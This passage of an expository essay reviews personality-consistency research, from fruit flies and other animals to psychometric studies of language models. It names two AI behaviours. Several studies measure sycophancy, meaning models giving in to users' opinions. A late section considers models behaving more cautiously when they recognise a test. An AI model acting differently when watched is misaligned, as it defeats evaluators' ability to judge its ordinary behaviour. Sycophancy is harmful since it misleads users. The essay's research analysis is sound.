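Ecologists have counterparts to both replies to Mischel. A reaction norm is the function that relates one individual's behavior to a gradient in its environment, such as temperature. If the function is a straight line, its height shows the animal's average behavior and its slope shows how strongly the animal responds to the gradient. *Behavioural reaction norms* (2010) treats the average as personality and the response as "plasticity", and describes the two as complementary. The average corresponds to what Epstein measured by aggregation. Differences in slope correspond to if-then signatures, although a signature can also cover situations that don't fall along any gradient, such as teasing and praise. If individuals' lines are parallel, the environment changes everyone's behavior equally and there is no interaction, but if they cross, the rank order changes. The main disagreement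 is over the word "personality", which for Mischel and Shoda includes the pattern of responses and for many ecologists does not. Some psychologists have moved closer to the ecologists' framework without separating personality from plasticity. *The evolutionary genetics of personality* (2007) defines human personality traits as reaction norms, and Nettle and Penke expected this idea to help unite the two fields.

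### Fruit flies in changed surroundings

In *Individuality across environmental context in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mathejczyk, Knief and colleagues (2026) asked whether individual fruit flies behave consistently across situations, the same question that divided psychologists about people after 1968. They note that most experiments on animal individuality use only one environment. Theirs varied the temperature, lighting, visual display and arena shape, and compared walking with flying.

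In the basic test, a fly walks on a round platform between two black stripes it can't reach. A camera records how much and how fast the fly walks, how quickly it turns, how steadily it holds a direction and how much it avoids the center. The researchers group these measures under exploration, attention and anxiety. They count avoiding the center as anxiety because researchers interpret it that way in mice.

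When 60 flies repeated the same test over three days, their behavior was highly consistent. The largest experiment tested 400 flies in eight environments, which combined two temperatures (23°C and 32°C), light or darkness, and a small round arena or a Y-shaped maze. The table gives correlations between the same flies' behavior before and after each kind of change.

| Behavior | Temperature or lighting changed | Arena changed |
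|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | .81 and .83 | .09 |
| Avoiding the center | .69 and .74 | .03 |
| Turning speed | .25 and .35 | .09 |

The share of time that flies spent walking was more consistent across arenas. Its correlations were between .26 and .40 whichever feature changed.

Heat made the flies more active on average, but those that were most active in the cool arena tended to remain so in the warm one. In another comparison, 54 flies moved between an arena lit by fluorescent tubes and one made of LED panels, with stripes of the same color, width and height. The group's averages hardly changed, but a fly's attention and anxiety scores in one arena did not predict its scores in the other. Changing the lighting equipment therefore altered the rank order of individuals far more than changing the temperature did, which a comparison of averages alone would miss.

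The low correlations between the round arena and the maze are harder to interpret. Between the two tests, the flies spent a night in separate vials and the researchers cooled them on ice. The night alone is unlikely to explain the change, given how consistent the 60 flies were over three days, but the cooling might have contributed. Avoiding the center of an open disk and avoiding the center of a narrow maze may also be different behaviors, a weakness shared by Newcomb's comparison of talking at the table with playing alone.

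Switching from flight to walking also disrupted behavior. The researchers glued 73 flies to steel pins, let them fly in front of a striped display, then freed them to walk in front of the same display. Only turning speed correlated significantly between flight and walking.

Mathejczyk and colleagues also calculated repeatability across environments after allowing for each environment's average effect, as in the second row of the table of repeatabilities. Most values were between about .1 and .6 for walking and between .2 and .4 for flight, while the value for avoiding the center was near zero. These figures may somewhat overstate cross-situational consistency, because the data included repeats of the same environment on different days.

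They compare their results to the situation-behavior profiles that Mischel and Shoda described in people. The comparison is plausible, but they did not calculate profile stability. Each of the 400 flies met each of the eight environments only once, so they could not tell whether a particular fly's pattern would recur.

There is indirect evidence that such patterns exist. Subtracting cross-situational consistency from temporal stability leaves the interaction's share of the variance within situations. In the invented example, .57 minus .21 is .36, which equals .25/.70. The flies behaved very consistently in the same arena but, on several measures, not at all consistently between arenas, which suggests a large interaction.

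A more direct test might be possible with 30 other flies, which flew in front of three displays on each of two days. If their profiles were pure noise, their average profile stability would usually fall within about .25 of zero.

### Which trait a repeatable behavior measures

High repeatability shows that individuals differ consistently in a test, but not what the test measures. Carter and colleagues' main example is boldness, which some biologists define as willingness to take risks, especially in new situations. Réale and colleagues restrict it to risky situations and exclude reactions to novelty. Researchers have tested boldness with unfamiliar objects, unfamiliar places and signs of a predator, and the results don't always agree.

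In one study, guppies that were bold in an open, unfamiliar arena also tended to be bold when emerging from a shelter, but neither measure correlated with their response to a novel object. Sunfish that reacted boldly to a threatening new stimulus were not especially bold toward new food. If three laboratories each used a different one of these tests, all three might find a repeatable trait and call it boldness, but their results could not be combined.

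A control test can also change how researchers interpret a measure. One team wanted to measure sticklebacks' boldness toward a predator in the next compartment, but the fish explored in much the same way when the compartment was empty. The team renamed the trait "exploration-avoidance of an altered environment". Repeatability alone could not have shown which name was more accurate, because the fish could have been perfectly repeatable under either.

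A single test can also measure more than one trait. In some open-field tests, the animal can enter the arena from its home cage when it chooses, and its behavior probably reveals something about its curiosity. In others, an experimenter puts the animal in the arena with no way out, and its movements are more likely to reflect fear.

Carter and colleagues still define personality as lasting differences in behavior, and propose to solve the labeling problem with methods from psychology. They recommend using several tests for each trait and checking that tests of the same trait correlate more strongly than tests of different traits. They also recommend varying the methods, since two tests may correlate merely because both use the same procedure.

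A simpler way to define a trait by behavior alone is to name it after the test. "Time taken to leave a shelter" is exact, and it is a trait if individuals differ in it consistently, whether or not it is related to courage. But researchers can use it to predict how the animals will respond to hawks only if they also observe them with hawks. Funder's objection to narrow traits applies here too.

Others object to calling such traits personality. Briffa and Greenaway concluded in 2011 from the highly repeatable behavior of a sea anemone that it has personality. Adolphs and Xu (2024), in *Which animals have personality?*, argue that the term should apply only to animals whose behavior lets observers infer a sufficiently rich set of psychological processes, including thought and emotion. They would use a different word for a biological trait that merely explains why behavior varies.

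Their proposal would prevent some misunderstandings, because readers naturally take "personality" to imply a mind. But most ecologists want to know how repeatable the anemone's trait is and how it affects survival, and renaming the trait wouldn't change either. For them, the behavior-only definition is adequate as long as nobody treats the trait as evidence of thoughts or feelings.

### Populations and individuals

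Repeatability describes a group rather than any one individual, as do correlations between people's behavior in two situations. Suppose hawks eat the boldest and the shyest lizards, and the variance among individuals falls from 37 to 18.5 while the variance within individuals stays at 63. Repeatability drops from .37 to about .23, although no surviving lizard has changed its behavior. *The timid invasion*, a 2023 study of voles and mice, therefore calls repeatability a "population-specific metric".

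Bell and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that some individuals are probably more consistent than others even where repeatability is significantly above zero. Research on how animals cope with stress supports this. "Proactive" animals tend to follow fixed routines while "reactive" ones respond more to changes around them, so an average over both groups may not describe either well.

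One defense of repeatability is that ecologists often want to know about the population. Natural selection can favor bold lizards over shy ones only if the lizards differ, so a measure that falls to zero when they don't is useful for studying evolution. Reporting the variance between lizards and the variance within each lizard alongside repeatability would also help, because it would show whether repeatability had fallen because the lizards became more alike or because each became more erratic.

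Researchers can also estimate consistency for each animal. The 2024 study *Active crocodiles are less sociable* followed 118 estuarine crocodiles over ten years. Repeatability was .37 for daily activity and .13 for sociability. The researchers also estimated how much each crocodile varied around its own average, and the uncertainty of each estimate. Two crocodiles that travel the same average distance can therefore differ in consistency, like the people in Fleeson's studies. But an animal's variability doesn't show when it will be active, so two equally variable crocodiles could still respond to the same conditions in opposite ways.

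## What tests of language models have found since 2023

In 2023 and 2024, researchers who gave personality questionnaires to language models found that the scores shifted when they reworded the questions or reordered the answer options. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) cite such shifts in *Machine individuality* to argue that the evidence for stable differences between models is still weak.

A shift in scores can be noise, a change that affects every model alike, or a stable reaction peculiar to one model. To tell these apart, researchers need the same table of individuals, situations and repeated occasions that psychologists used for people, and they first have to decide what counts as each. An individual can be a model, or one model under a persona prompt, which is an instruction to act as a described character. A situation can be a question, a scenario or a particular wording. A repeated occasion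 is usually another answer to the same prompt, because a model's output is normally partly random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero there is almost none.

These repeats take far less work than watching a child for 167 hours. They also leave out nearly everything that changes between two real occasions, so agreement between them is a very lenient test of temporal stability.

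### Reordered questions and described circumstances

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, collected more than 2 million responses from 25 models that anyone can download and run. Their test, PERSIST, used two standard questionnaires with 71 questions in total. It treated each model as the individual and the order or wording of the questions as the situation, which changed with every run. The researchers set the temperature to zero in most experiments, so the variation in answers came mainly from these changes. Models answered the questions one at a time in a single conversation, so a new order also changed the questions and answers that came before each question.

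Even models with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) varied in their answers to the same question, with a standard deviation above .3 on a five-point scale. Larger models' answers varied less, but Tosato and colleagues point out that these answers were also more extreme and so may have had less room to vary. Answers usually varied more when models wrote out their reasoning first. Including the earlier conversation made smaller models less consistent and the four largest more consistent.

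Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the foundations for genuine behavioral consistency. This claim goes well beyond their results, which show how much each model's answers vary but not whether models keep their rank order. Suppose the models' usual answers to a question have a standard deviation of .6. With a standard deviation of .3 within each model, the variances are .36 among models and .09 within them. Repeatability, the share of total variance that lies among models, would then be .36/.45, or .80. If the usual answers had a standard deviation of only .2, repeatability would be about .31. PERSIST does not report repeatability.

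*Stick to your Role!* (2024) measured cross-situational consistency, with characters played by a language model as the individuals and conversations on different topics as the situations. After each conversation, the model answered a questionnaire about the character's values, and the study correlated the characters' scores after one topic with their scores after another. For Mixtral, this correlation fell as the conversations became longer, but the order of importance among each character's values stayed about equally stable. This can happen if every character drifts toward the same order, for example with kindness first and power last. Each character then looks consistent while the differences between characters disappear, which is why the camp researchers subtracted what was usual in each situation.

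Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, changed the circumstances instead of the questions. They told four models, and two agent programs built around one of those models, that they were in one of six places, such as a bar, or had been through one of six life events, such as a divorce. They then gave them a personality questionnaire with a maximum score of 60 for each trait. The individual was a model or agent, and the situation was the described circumstance. Five repeated trials without any such description gave almost identical scores.

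Some circumstances changed the scores substantially. After a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points after a marriage or the start of a relationship. AutoGen, an agent program running on GPT-4o-mini, lost nearly 20 points of conscientiousness in several of the places, whereas GPT-4o-mini alone typically lost about 2. Anyone who attributes a trait to a model therefore has to specify whether the trait belongs to the model alone or to the model with its surrounding software.

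These figures are average shifts, which count toward the situation effect if all models shift together and toward the interaction if they don't. Yu and colleagues did not test whether each model's pattern of shifts recurred in a second round. Developers have since replaced several of these models. It is debatable whether "you have recently lost your job" describes a situation, since the same sentence could appear in a persona prompt.

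Persona prompts create another problem for rank-order coefficients. Researchers decide how different the personas are, and if they set them far apart, few circumstances could reverse their order. When Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be high or low in extraversion, it scored 52.5 and 20.9 respectively. A simulated divorce lowered the high score by 3.3 and raised the low score by 0.7, which left the two personas nearly 28 points apart.

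Rewording a persona prompt can change the persona's self-reported scores. *Stable Personas* (2026) had models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and described each level in three ways. The moderate persona's average self-reported score was 15.1, 19.3 or 21.1, depending on the description. The low persona always averaged below 2 and the high persona above 28, so the order of the three never changed.

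### Personas in police scenarios

*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) came closer to observing behavior by using situational judgment tests, in which the model reads about a realistic problem and chooses among plausible actions. The individuals were invented police officers, each with a life history and one of several working styles, such as "problem solver" or "avoider". The situations were policing scenarios with six possible responses, one for each trait in a six-trait model of personality. The repeats were separate sampling runs. The study analyzed 4 million responses, mostly from Gemma-3-4b, a small open model.

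The scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variance in responses and the persona's average effect for 3.8%. The remaining 57.3% contains both the persona-by-scenario interaction and noise. The scenario effect doesn't change the personas' rank order, so it is left out of the calculation of cross-situational consistency, which is 3.8/(3.8 + 57.3), or about .06. This is less than half of what Newcomb found among boys at camp.

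Temporal stability and profile stability depend on how much of the remaining 57.3% is noise and how much is interaction. If it is all noise, temporal stability is also about .06 and profile stability is zero. If it is all interaction, both are 1, and each officer has a perfectly stable if-then signature. Yost and colleagues argue from the rarity of ties (5.3%) that the remainder isn't random, but this evidence is indirect. They could have tested the claim directly by estimating the interaction from the repeated runs.

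They also report that trait scores were reliable across runs, with coefficients above .86. This is compatible with a consistency of .06, for the reason Epstein gave. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averages over 100 scenarios would correlate about .87 with averages over 100 others. Reliability across runs should be even higher, because the runs repeated the same scenarios and so preserved each persona's reactions to them.

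### Each model's pattern across words

Kriegmair and Wulff did separate the interaction from noise. They asked ten open models to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or masculine a word is. They treated each model as an individual and each word as a situation, and they repeated each prompt to get five answers per word, for a total of 74.9 million ratings.

Their statistical model is the standard one with different names for its terms. They use "trait" for the effect of the word, because it reflects what all the language models agree on, "bias" for a language model's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and "idiosyncrasy" for the model-by-word interaction. On average, the word accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the interaction for 16.9%. The interaction's share ranged from 4.8% for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0% for ratings of how masculine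 or feminine it is.

To check that the interaction wasn't due to chance, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated 100 data sets for each scale with realistic word effects, model effects and noise, but no interaction. The analysis attributed less than .033% of the variance in these data to the interaction. With millions of ratings, even a trivial interaction would pass this test, so the interaction's 16.9% share of the variance in the real data is more impressive than its statistical significance.

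The published averages also give a rough lower limit for profile stability. The word and the interaction together account for 49.0% of the variance, and bias and noise account for the other 51.0%. If all of that 51.0% were noise, two profiles of single ratings from the same model would correlate 16.9/(16.9 + 51.0), or about .25, after subtracting each word's usual rating. Averages of five ratings would correlate about .62. The true correlations are higher if some of the 51.0% is bias. Because each profile covers more than 100,000 words, chance affects these correlations much less than it affected those for the five-point profiles of the children at camp.

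A model can have a stable profile simply because it uses the ends of every scale more than other models do. It will then rate exciting words as especially exciting and dull ones as especially dull. Subtracting its general bias doesn't remove this pattern, so it counts as interaction. The study's other main test makes this unlikely to explain the whole result. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one scale from its deviations on the other 13, then made the same prediction from other models' deviations. If models differed only in how far they stretched the scales, another model's deviations would have predicted almost as well as the model's own. Instead, a model's own deviations explained between 1.74 and 3.43 times as much variance.

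The larger limitation is that all five repeats used the same wording. If a model rates "nurse" as unusually feminine only when the instructions describe the scale in one particular way, the rating still counts as a lasting reaction to "nurse". Comparing across scales helps somewhat, since the question differs for each scale, but the prompts have much the same format. Repeating the test with reworded instructions would show how much of the 16.9% remains. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns persist when words appear in context and whether they predict anything else a model does.

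### Response bias in questionnaire scores

Wulff also co-wrote a study that reached a much less favorable conclusion about questionnaires, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026). It tested 56 models with 29 measures of personality and risk-taking. The individual was a model, and the situations were the questions or tasks. The main analysis compared answers to questions worded in opposite directions, rather than answers to repeats of the same question.

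A questionnaire on neuroticism includes statements such as "I worry about things" and reversed statements such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person agrees with statements of the first type and disagrees with the reversed ones. A respondent who tends to choose high numbers whatever the statement agrees with both. If θ is the trait, b is this response bias and m is the midpoint of the scale, the expected averages are:

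- ordinary statements: θ + b
- reversed statements: 2m – θ + b

On a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, an anxious respondent with a trait level of θ = 4 and no response bias (b = 0) averages 4 on items that describe anxiety and 2 on reverse-worded items. A respondent with θ = 3 and b = 1 averages 4 on both. The two averages should therefore correlate negatively when respondents differ mainly in the trait and positively when they differ mainly in bias.

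Across five broad traits, the correlations between the two averages ranged from –.69 to –.82 among 20,993 people and from +.61 to +.81 among the 56 models. If the two averages are equally spread out and contain little noise, the share of variance due to bias is (1 + r)/2. For neuroticism, this formula gives 9% for people (r = –.82) and 84% for models (r = +.68). Across the five traits, Meyer and colleagues estimate 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

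Five models gave the same number to every question. Without them, the correlations fell slightly but stayed positive. Ten proprietary models, the most capable in the study, were less biased than the open models but still more biased than people on most traits.

A preference for high numbers is a serious problem for aggregation, because averaging removes only what varies from one question to the next. Sixty questions all worded in the same direction would measure that preference very reliably, and researchers might well mistake it for neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues found that a measure's apparent reliability in models depended almost entirely on how far its wording made the trait and the bias push answers in opposite directions.

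The bias also affects choices. Given two gambles, a model may tend to choose whichever is labeled B, so if a researcher always gives that label to the riskier gamble, the model will appear to favor risk. Under a behavior-only definition, the model can still have a trait, since its preference for B may be stable and distinctive. The researcher's mistake is to call that trait a taste for risk, much as biologists first mistook sticklebacks' exploration for boldness toward a predator.

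The two studies are compatible because the word study subtracted each model's general bias before measuring the interaction. Together they suggest that a model's average score on a human questionnaire mostly measures how it uses the scale, while its pattern of answers across items may contain something more specific.

### Self-reports and behavior

*The Personality Illusion* compared 18 models' questionnaire answers with their behavior in tasks drawn from psychology. The models, with or without personas, served as the individuals, and the tasks as the situations. Training models to follow instructions made their answers more stable, but the answers rarely predicted behavior, and the associations that did appear often differed in direction from those found in people. Persona prompts changed the answers much more than the behavior.

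One possible explanation is that human trait words don't suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 questions about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. Contreras then collected five responses from each model to each of 20 ordinary user requests, treating the models as individuals, the requests as situations, and the five responses as repeats. Three other language models scored all 2,500 responses, and human raters scored 300 of them.

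The models' self-reports were stable, with correlations of at least .965 between runs, but their average correlation with the human ratings was .09. The correlation was higher for wordiness, at .40, although self-reported wordiness correlated only .12 with the number of words a model produced. The correlation for caution was –.14. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports described it as far less guarded than the average model, while raters considered it slightly more guarded.

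Imprecise ratings can't explain the whole gap. Human raters and the language models acting as judges agreed moderately, with an average correlation of .51, and human ratings were most reliable for caution. But the reliability of the human ratings ranged from only .31 to .62, even though each model's score typically combined 37 ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two single ratings of the same model would correlate only about .01 to .04. This low correlation reflects both disagreement among raters and differences between requests, which the reliability coefficient doesn't separate.

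Contreras also found that the 25 models' rankings on direct questions were unrelated to their rankings on short scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of –.07. In *Stable Personas*, models given no ADHD description rated themselves 14.7 on average, about the same as models given one of the moderate persona's descriptions. Observers rated the models with no description 2.2, compared with at least 13.4 for those with the moderate persona.

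Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, looked for conditions in which self-reports do predict behavior. They tested 11 models on taking risks in a card game, giving in to others' opinions (sycophancy), judging their own confidence honestly, and associating social groups with stereotypes. Some questionnaires asked about broad traits, while others asked about the specific behavior, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game.

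When models answered the questionnaire and did the task in the same conversation, their answers to the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to the correlations found in people. Broad traits correlated no more than .07 with the same behavior. This resembles Funder's observation that prediction improves as the question gets closer to the act.

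Kocielnik and colleagues then put the task in a separate conversation, where the model could no longer see its self-report answers. The correlation between self-report and behavior fell from .67 to .53 for honesty, but from .47 to –.07 for sycophancy. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link overall. Persona prompts made self-reports more stable between conversations in three-quarters of the comparisons, but didn't restore the link in any model that had lost it.

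The same experiment measured the consistency of behavior itself. Each "individual" was one of about 54 combinations of settings, instructions and questionnaire version for a single model, so the correlations don't compare different models. The situations differed in whether the questionnaire came earlier in the conversation, and a matched run in a separate conversation replaced a repeat measurement.

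| Behavior | Correlation between the two kinds of conversation |
|---|---|
| Stereotyped associations | .98 |
| Honesty about confidence | .45 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | .41 |
| Sycophancy | –.02 |

One model's correlation for sycophancy was –.96, so the settings that made it most compliant in one kind of conversation made it least compliant in the other. The model was apparently responding partly to the questionnaire itself.

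These results make the case for defining traits by behavior alone stronger for language models than for adult humans. For most of the traits in the 25-model study, the models' descriptions of themselves provided almost no information about how they behave. Those descriptions are still behavior, so a model that reliably describes itself as cautious has a trait in that narrow sense, but the trait isn't caution. Researchers therefore can't use a questionnaire in place of observation, and the sycophancy result shows that observed behavior may itself be unstable.

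### Too little response to context

Other evidence suggests that models sometimes respond too little to circumstances that matter. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions involving values, each with one of six psychological profiles. They report that the models detected that a profile was present but gave nearly the same answer whichever it was, so a panicking student and a confident one would get essentially the same reply.

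The profiles described the user the model was answering, not a character for the model to play. The experiment therefore shows that models adapted little to their audience, but it didn't test whether a persona would react to its own circumstances. Harry and colleagues consider the models' sameness a fault because each person varies so much. In posts by 1,667 Reddit users, they attributed about 74% of the variation in psychological profiles to differences within a person. That share includes measurement error, which may be large, since their two methods of scoring the same trait correlated only .06 on average.

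A persona's answers can vary unusually little when the prompt stays the same. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and answer a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate conversations, with the persona as the individual and each conversation as a repeated measurement. In 30% of question-condition combinations, the score was identical all 50 times. But after a neutral conversation of nine exchanges, scores had drifted upward in four of five models.

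In PTCBench's comparison with people, described places changed the models' scores less than real places change people's. The average coefficients were .02 to .08 for the models and .32 to .80 for people. Yu and colleagues conclude that models overreact to life events, but their averages support this better for some models than for others. Claude's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points after a described divorce, yet its average coefficient for divorce was .07, close to the human figure of .05.

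A model's answers can therefore change with the order of questions but hardly change with the state of the person asking. A single measure of prompt sensitivity would combine the two effects, although a user would probably want answers to depend less on question order and more on the user's state.

### Which coefficients the studies estimated

The table lists the closest each study came to measuring cross-situational consistency, temporal stability or profile stability. None of the studies measured whether a model's profile of behavior across realistic situations recurs when the wording changes. Contreras's 2,500 responses could partly answer this, because every model answered every request five times. Word counts would be enough to calculate all three coefficients for wordiness without raters, though only for one wording of each request.

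| Study | Individual | Situation | Repeat | What it estimated | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tosato and colleagues | Model | Order or wording of questions | New order or paraphrase | Spread of each model's answers | All three coefficients |
| *Stick to your Role!* | Character | Topic of conversation | Questionnaire after another topic | Cross-situational consistency of stated values | Consistency of behavior beyond the questionnaire |
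| Yu and colleagues | Model or agent | Described place or event | Five neutral trials | Average shift in scores | All three coefficients |
| Yost and colleagues | Persona | Police scenario | Sampling run | Stability of average scores (above .86); shares that imply cross-situational consistency of about .06 | Profile stability |
| Kriegmair and Wulff | Model | Word | Same prompt again | Interaction (16.9%), which implies profile stability of at least about .25 for single ratings | Profile stability under new wording |
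| Meyer and colleagues | Model | Question or task | Oppositely worded questions | Share of differences due to response bias (81–90%) | All three coefficients with bias removed |
| *The Personality Illusion* | Model, with or without a persona | Psychological task | Not specified in its summary | Whether self-reports predict behavior | Not clear from its summary |
| Contreras | Model | User request | Five responses | Temporal stability of self-reports (at least .965); their correlation with rated behavior (.09) | All three coefficients for behavior |
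| Kocielnik and colleagues | Settings of one model | Questionnaire in the same conversation or not | Matched run | Consistency of behavior between conversations (–.02 to .98) | Rank order among models; profile stability |
| *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* | Persona | Clinical questionnaire | 50 conversations | Spread of scores between conversations | Consistency of behavior beyond the questionnaire |

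## Which resolution suits a system that reacts to its prompt

Before researchers can test whether a model's profile of behavior survives a change of wording, they have to decide what the profile belongs to. A child at a summer camp is one individual, but a language model can run under thousands of different instructions at once. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers have not agreed whether to treat a model as an individual, a population or something else, and argue that they shouldn't decide case by case without giving reasons.

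One workable rule treats each combination of weights and system prompt as an individual. The weights are the model's parameters, and the system prompt is a standing instruction that an operator places before every conversation, so the same weights with two different system prompts are two individuals. Whatever a user types is part of the situation. This rule matches how most people encounter these systems. A bank's customers, for example, deal with the model and the bank's instructions together.

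### Persona prompts as individuals or situations

A persona prompt can count as part of the individual or part of the situation, and the choice changes what the same data can show. It is part of the individual if it stays in place throughout the conversations under study, and part of the situation if researchers vary it to see how one model reacts.

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn dialogues. The prompts made it a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics store or a customer there, and some also described it as high in one of five broad traits. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the personality that came across. The table shows the estimated shares of variance for English dialogues with no instruction about style. Each row compares prompts that specify the trait with prompts that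 specify none, and the last column shows what remains after subtracting the other three.

| Rated trait | Trait prompt | Role | Trait prompt by role | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .254 | .424 | .122 | .200 |
| Conscientiousness | .134 | .171 | .200 | .495 |
| Extraversion | .291 | .245 | .000 | .464 |
| Agreeableness | .053 | .077 | .019 | .851 |
| Neuroticism | .926 | .031 | .009 | .034 |

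If each persona is an individual and each role is a situation, the first column of numbers is the person effect and the third is the person-by-situation interaction. Conscientiousness then seems to fit if-then signatures, because the interaction is larger than either main effect. Neuroticism looks like a typical trait, because the prompt determines nearly all the variation.

If the individual is GPT-5.2, however, all three columns describe the effects of situations, even though the dialogues are the same. The experiment then contains only one individual, and without variation among individuals, nobody can calculate cross-situational consistency or temporal stability from it.

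The distinction between persona and role is debatable, because "You are conscientious" and "you are a salesperson" are both sentences in a prompt, and Nagao and colleagues could have treated the salesperson as a persona. The shares also depend on how strongly the researchers worded each trait. Some of the remainder is probably disagreement about the ratings rather than variation in behavior. When a second model rated the same dialogues, its scores correlated .90 with Gemini's for neuroticism but only .50 for agreeableness.

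Treating personas as individuals creates a further difficulty when they stand in for real people. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to simulate the 1,667 Reddit users from Harry and colleagues' earlier study, each of whom had posted in three different forums. With fixed personas, differences between personas accounted for 91% of the variation in five broad traits, compared with about 1% for differences between the real users. Mentioning the forum in the prompt lowered the personas' share only to 80%. The share fell to 29% when a separate step first chose an identity to suit the forum and the model then acted it out.

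The figure of 1% is suspiciously low, since even Newcomb's campers had an average correlation of .14 across situations. The real users' scores came from the text of their posts, where two methods of scoring a trait had barely agreed. The model produced its ratings directly. Noise in the human scores therefore probably explains part of the gap between 91% and 1%, though only a great deal of noise could explain all of it.

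Harry and Feng also prove a limit on fixed personas. The output of such a simulation can depend only on the persona, the situation and chance. If the persona contains no information about how a particular person differs from others of the same type, the simulation can't reproduce those differences, however large the model is. A persona may still have its own if-then signature, because the model may respond in a stable way to the combination of persona and situation, but this signature need not resemble that of the person the persona describes.

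### An invented example with classes and wordings

A table of prompts needs one more level than the table for the camp, because each class of context includes many wordings. "The user insists on a wrong answer" is a class of context, and each message of that kind is a wording. Suppose researchers give many models the same prompts and score how far each reply gives in to the user. The variance shares below are invented.

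| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | .05 |
| Context class | .40 |
| Model-by-class interaction | .15 |
| Wording within a class | .05 |
| Model-by-wording interaction | .25 |
| Sampling (chance differences between replies to one prompt) | .10 |

The effects of class and wording are the same for every model, so they don't change the models' rank order. The other four shares add up to .55. How well one set of replies predicts the models' rank order in another set depends on what the two sets have in common.

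| The second set of replies answers | What both sets share | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| The identical prompt | Model, model-by-class, model-by-wording | .45/.55 ≈ .82 |
| A new wording in the same class | Model, model-by-class | .20/.55 ≈ .36 |
| A prompt from a new class | Model | .05/.55 ≈ .09 |

A researcher who only repeated prompts would conclude that the models have very stable traits, and one who only changed the class would find almost none. Collecting more replies to each prompt would not reconcile these conclusions, because with unlimited replies the first correlation would reach 1, but the second would rise only to .44 and the third to .11.

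Both replies to Mischel succeed in this example. If researchers average each model's behavior over 50 classes, with one prompt from each, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of .05/(.05 + .50/50), or about .83, with averages over 50 other classes. Once the usual score for each prompt is subtracted, profile stability is .15/(.15 + .25 + .10), or .30, with one wording per class. With ten wordings per class, it rises to .15/(.15 + .35/10), or about .81.

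Estimating an average reliably requires prompts from many classes, whereas a signature requires many wordings within each class.

### What an average leaves out

An average over prompts, like an average over a child's situations, needs a stated population. Averages over fifty prompts from a single class would correlate about .97 with averages over fifty more from that class, but only about .24 with averages from a different class. Although the .97 is higher than the .83 for fifty classes, it describes behavior in much narrower circumstances.

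Even with a well-chosen population, models that behave differently can have the same average failure rate. Suppose a service receives prompts from 20 equally common classes, and each of three models misbehaves on 5% of the prompts. One model fails at random. Another always fails on certain wordings, which are scattered evenly among the classes. A third fails on every prompt in one class and on no others. Researchers could tell the models apart by running more tests after a failure.

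| Pattern of failure | Overall | Same prompt again | New wording, same class | Prompt from another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| On certain wordings | 5% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| In one class | 5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The difference matters when the mix of prompts changes. If the dangerous class makes up 40% of prompts at another service, the third model will misbehave on 40% of all prompts there, and the other two will still misbehave on 5%. If the original test had omitted that class, the third model would have received a perfect score.

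Tests can form such a class. If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognizes a test, every prompt it recognizes as a test belongs to the same class, however varied the prompts look. Adding another thousand such prompts will make the average more precise but reveal little about ordinary use. Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern, since the settings that made models more sycophantic after a questionnaire did not, on average, make them more sycophantic without it.

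An if-then signature can record this difference if the condition is observable. "If the model believes that this is a test" describes an inner state, like "if he feels teased" at the camp. A behavior-only definition would need a condition such as "if the prompt names a known test" or "if the conversation begins with a questionnaire". Researchers then need comparable prompts without these cues, preferably from records of ordinary use. If they find no difference, the model may still be reacting to a cue they didn't think of.

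### Why identical prompts prove little

Signatures have their own problem in language models, because a fixed model with randomness turned off will normally give the same reply to the same prompt. Its profile over any list of prompts will therefore be perfectly stable, as would almost any computer program's. A program that turned each prompt into a number by an arbitrary fixed rule would have a profile stability of 1, even though its response to one prompt couldn't be used to predict its response to another.

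In the invented example, profile stability is .80 when both samples use the same prompts and .30 when the second uses new wordings. For the arbitrary program, stability would fall from 1 to about zero. An if-then pattern should therefore count as a trait of a model only if it holds for wordings that weren't used to find it.

The camp study met this condition without special effort. No two incidents of teasing were the same, so the second sample of occasions automatically contained the equivalent of new wordings. Researchers who study language models have to add this variety deliberately. Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings, for example, did not include it.

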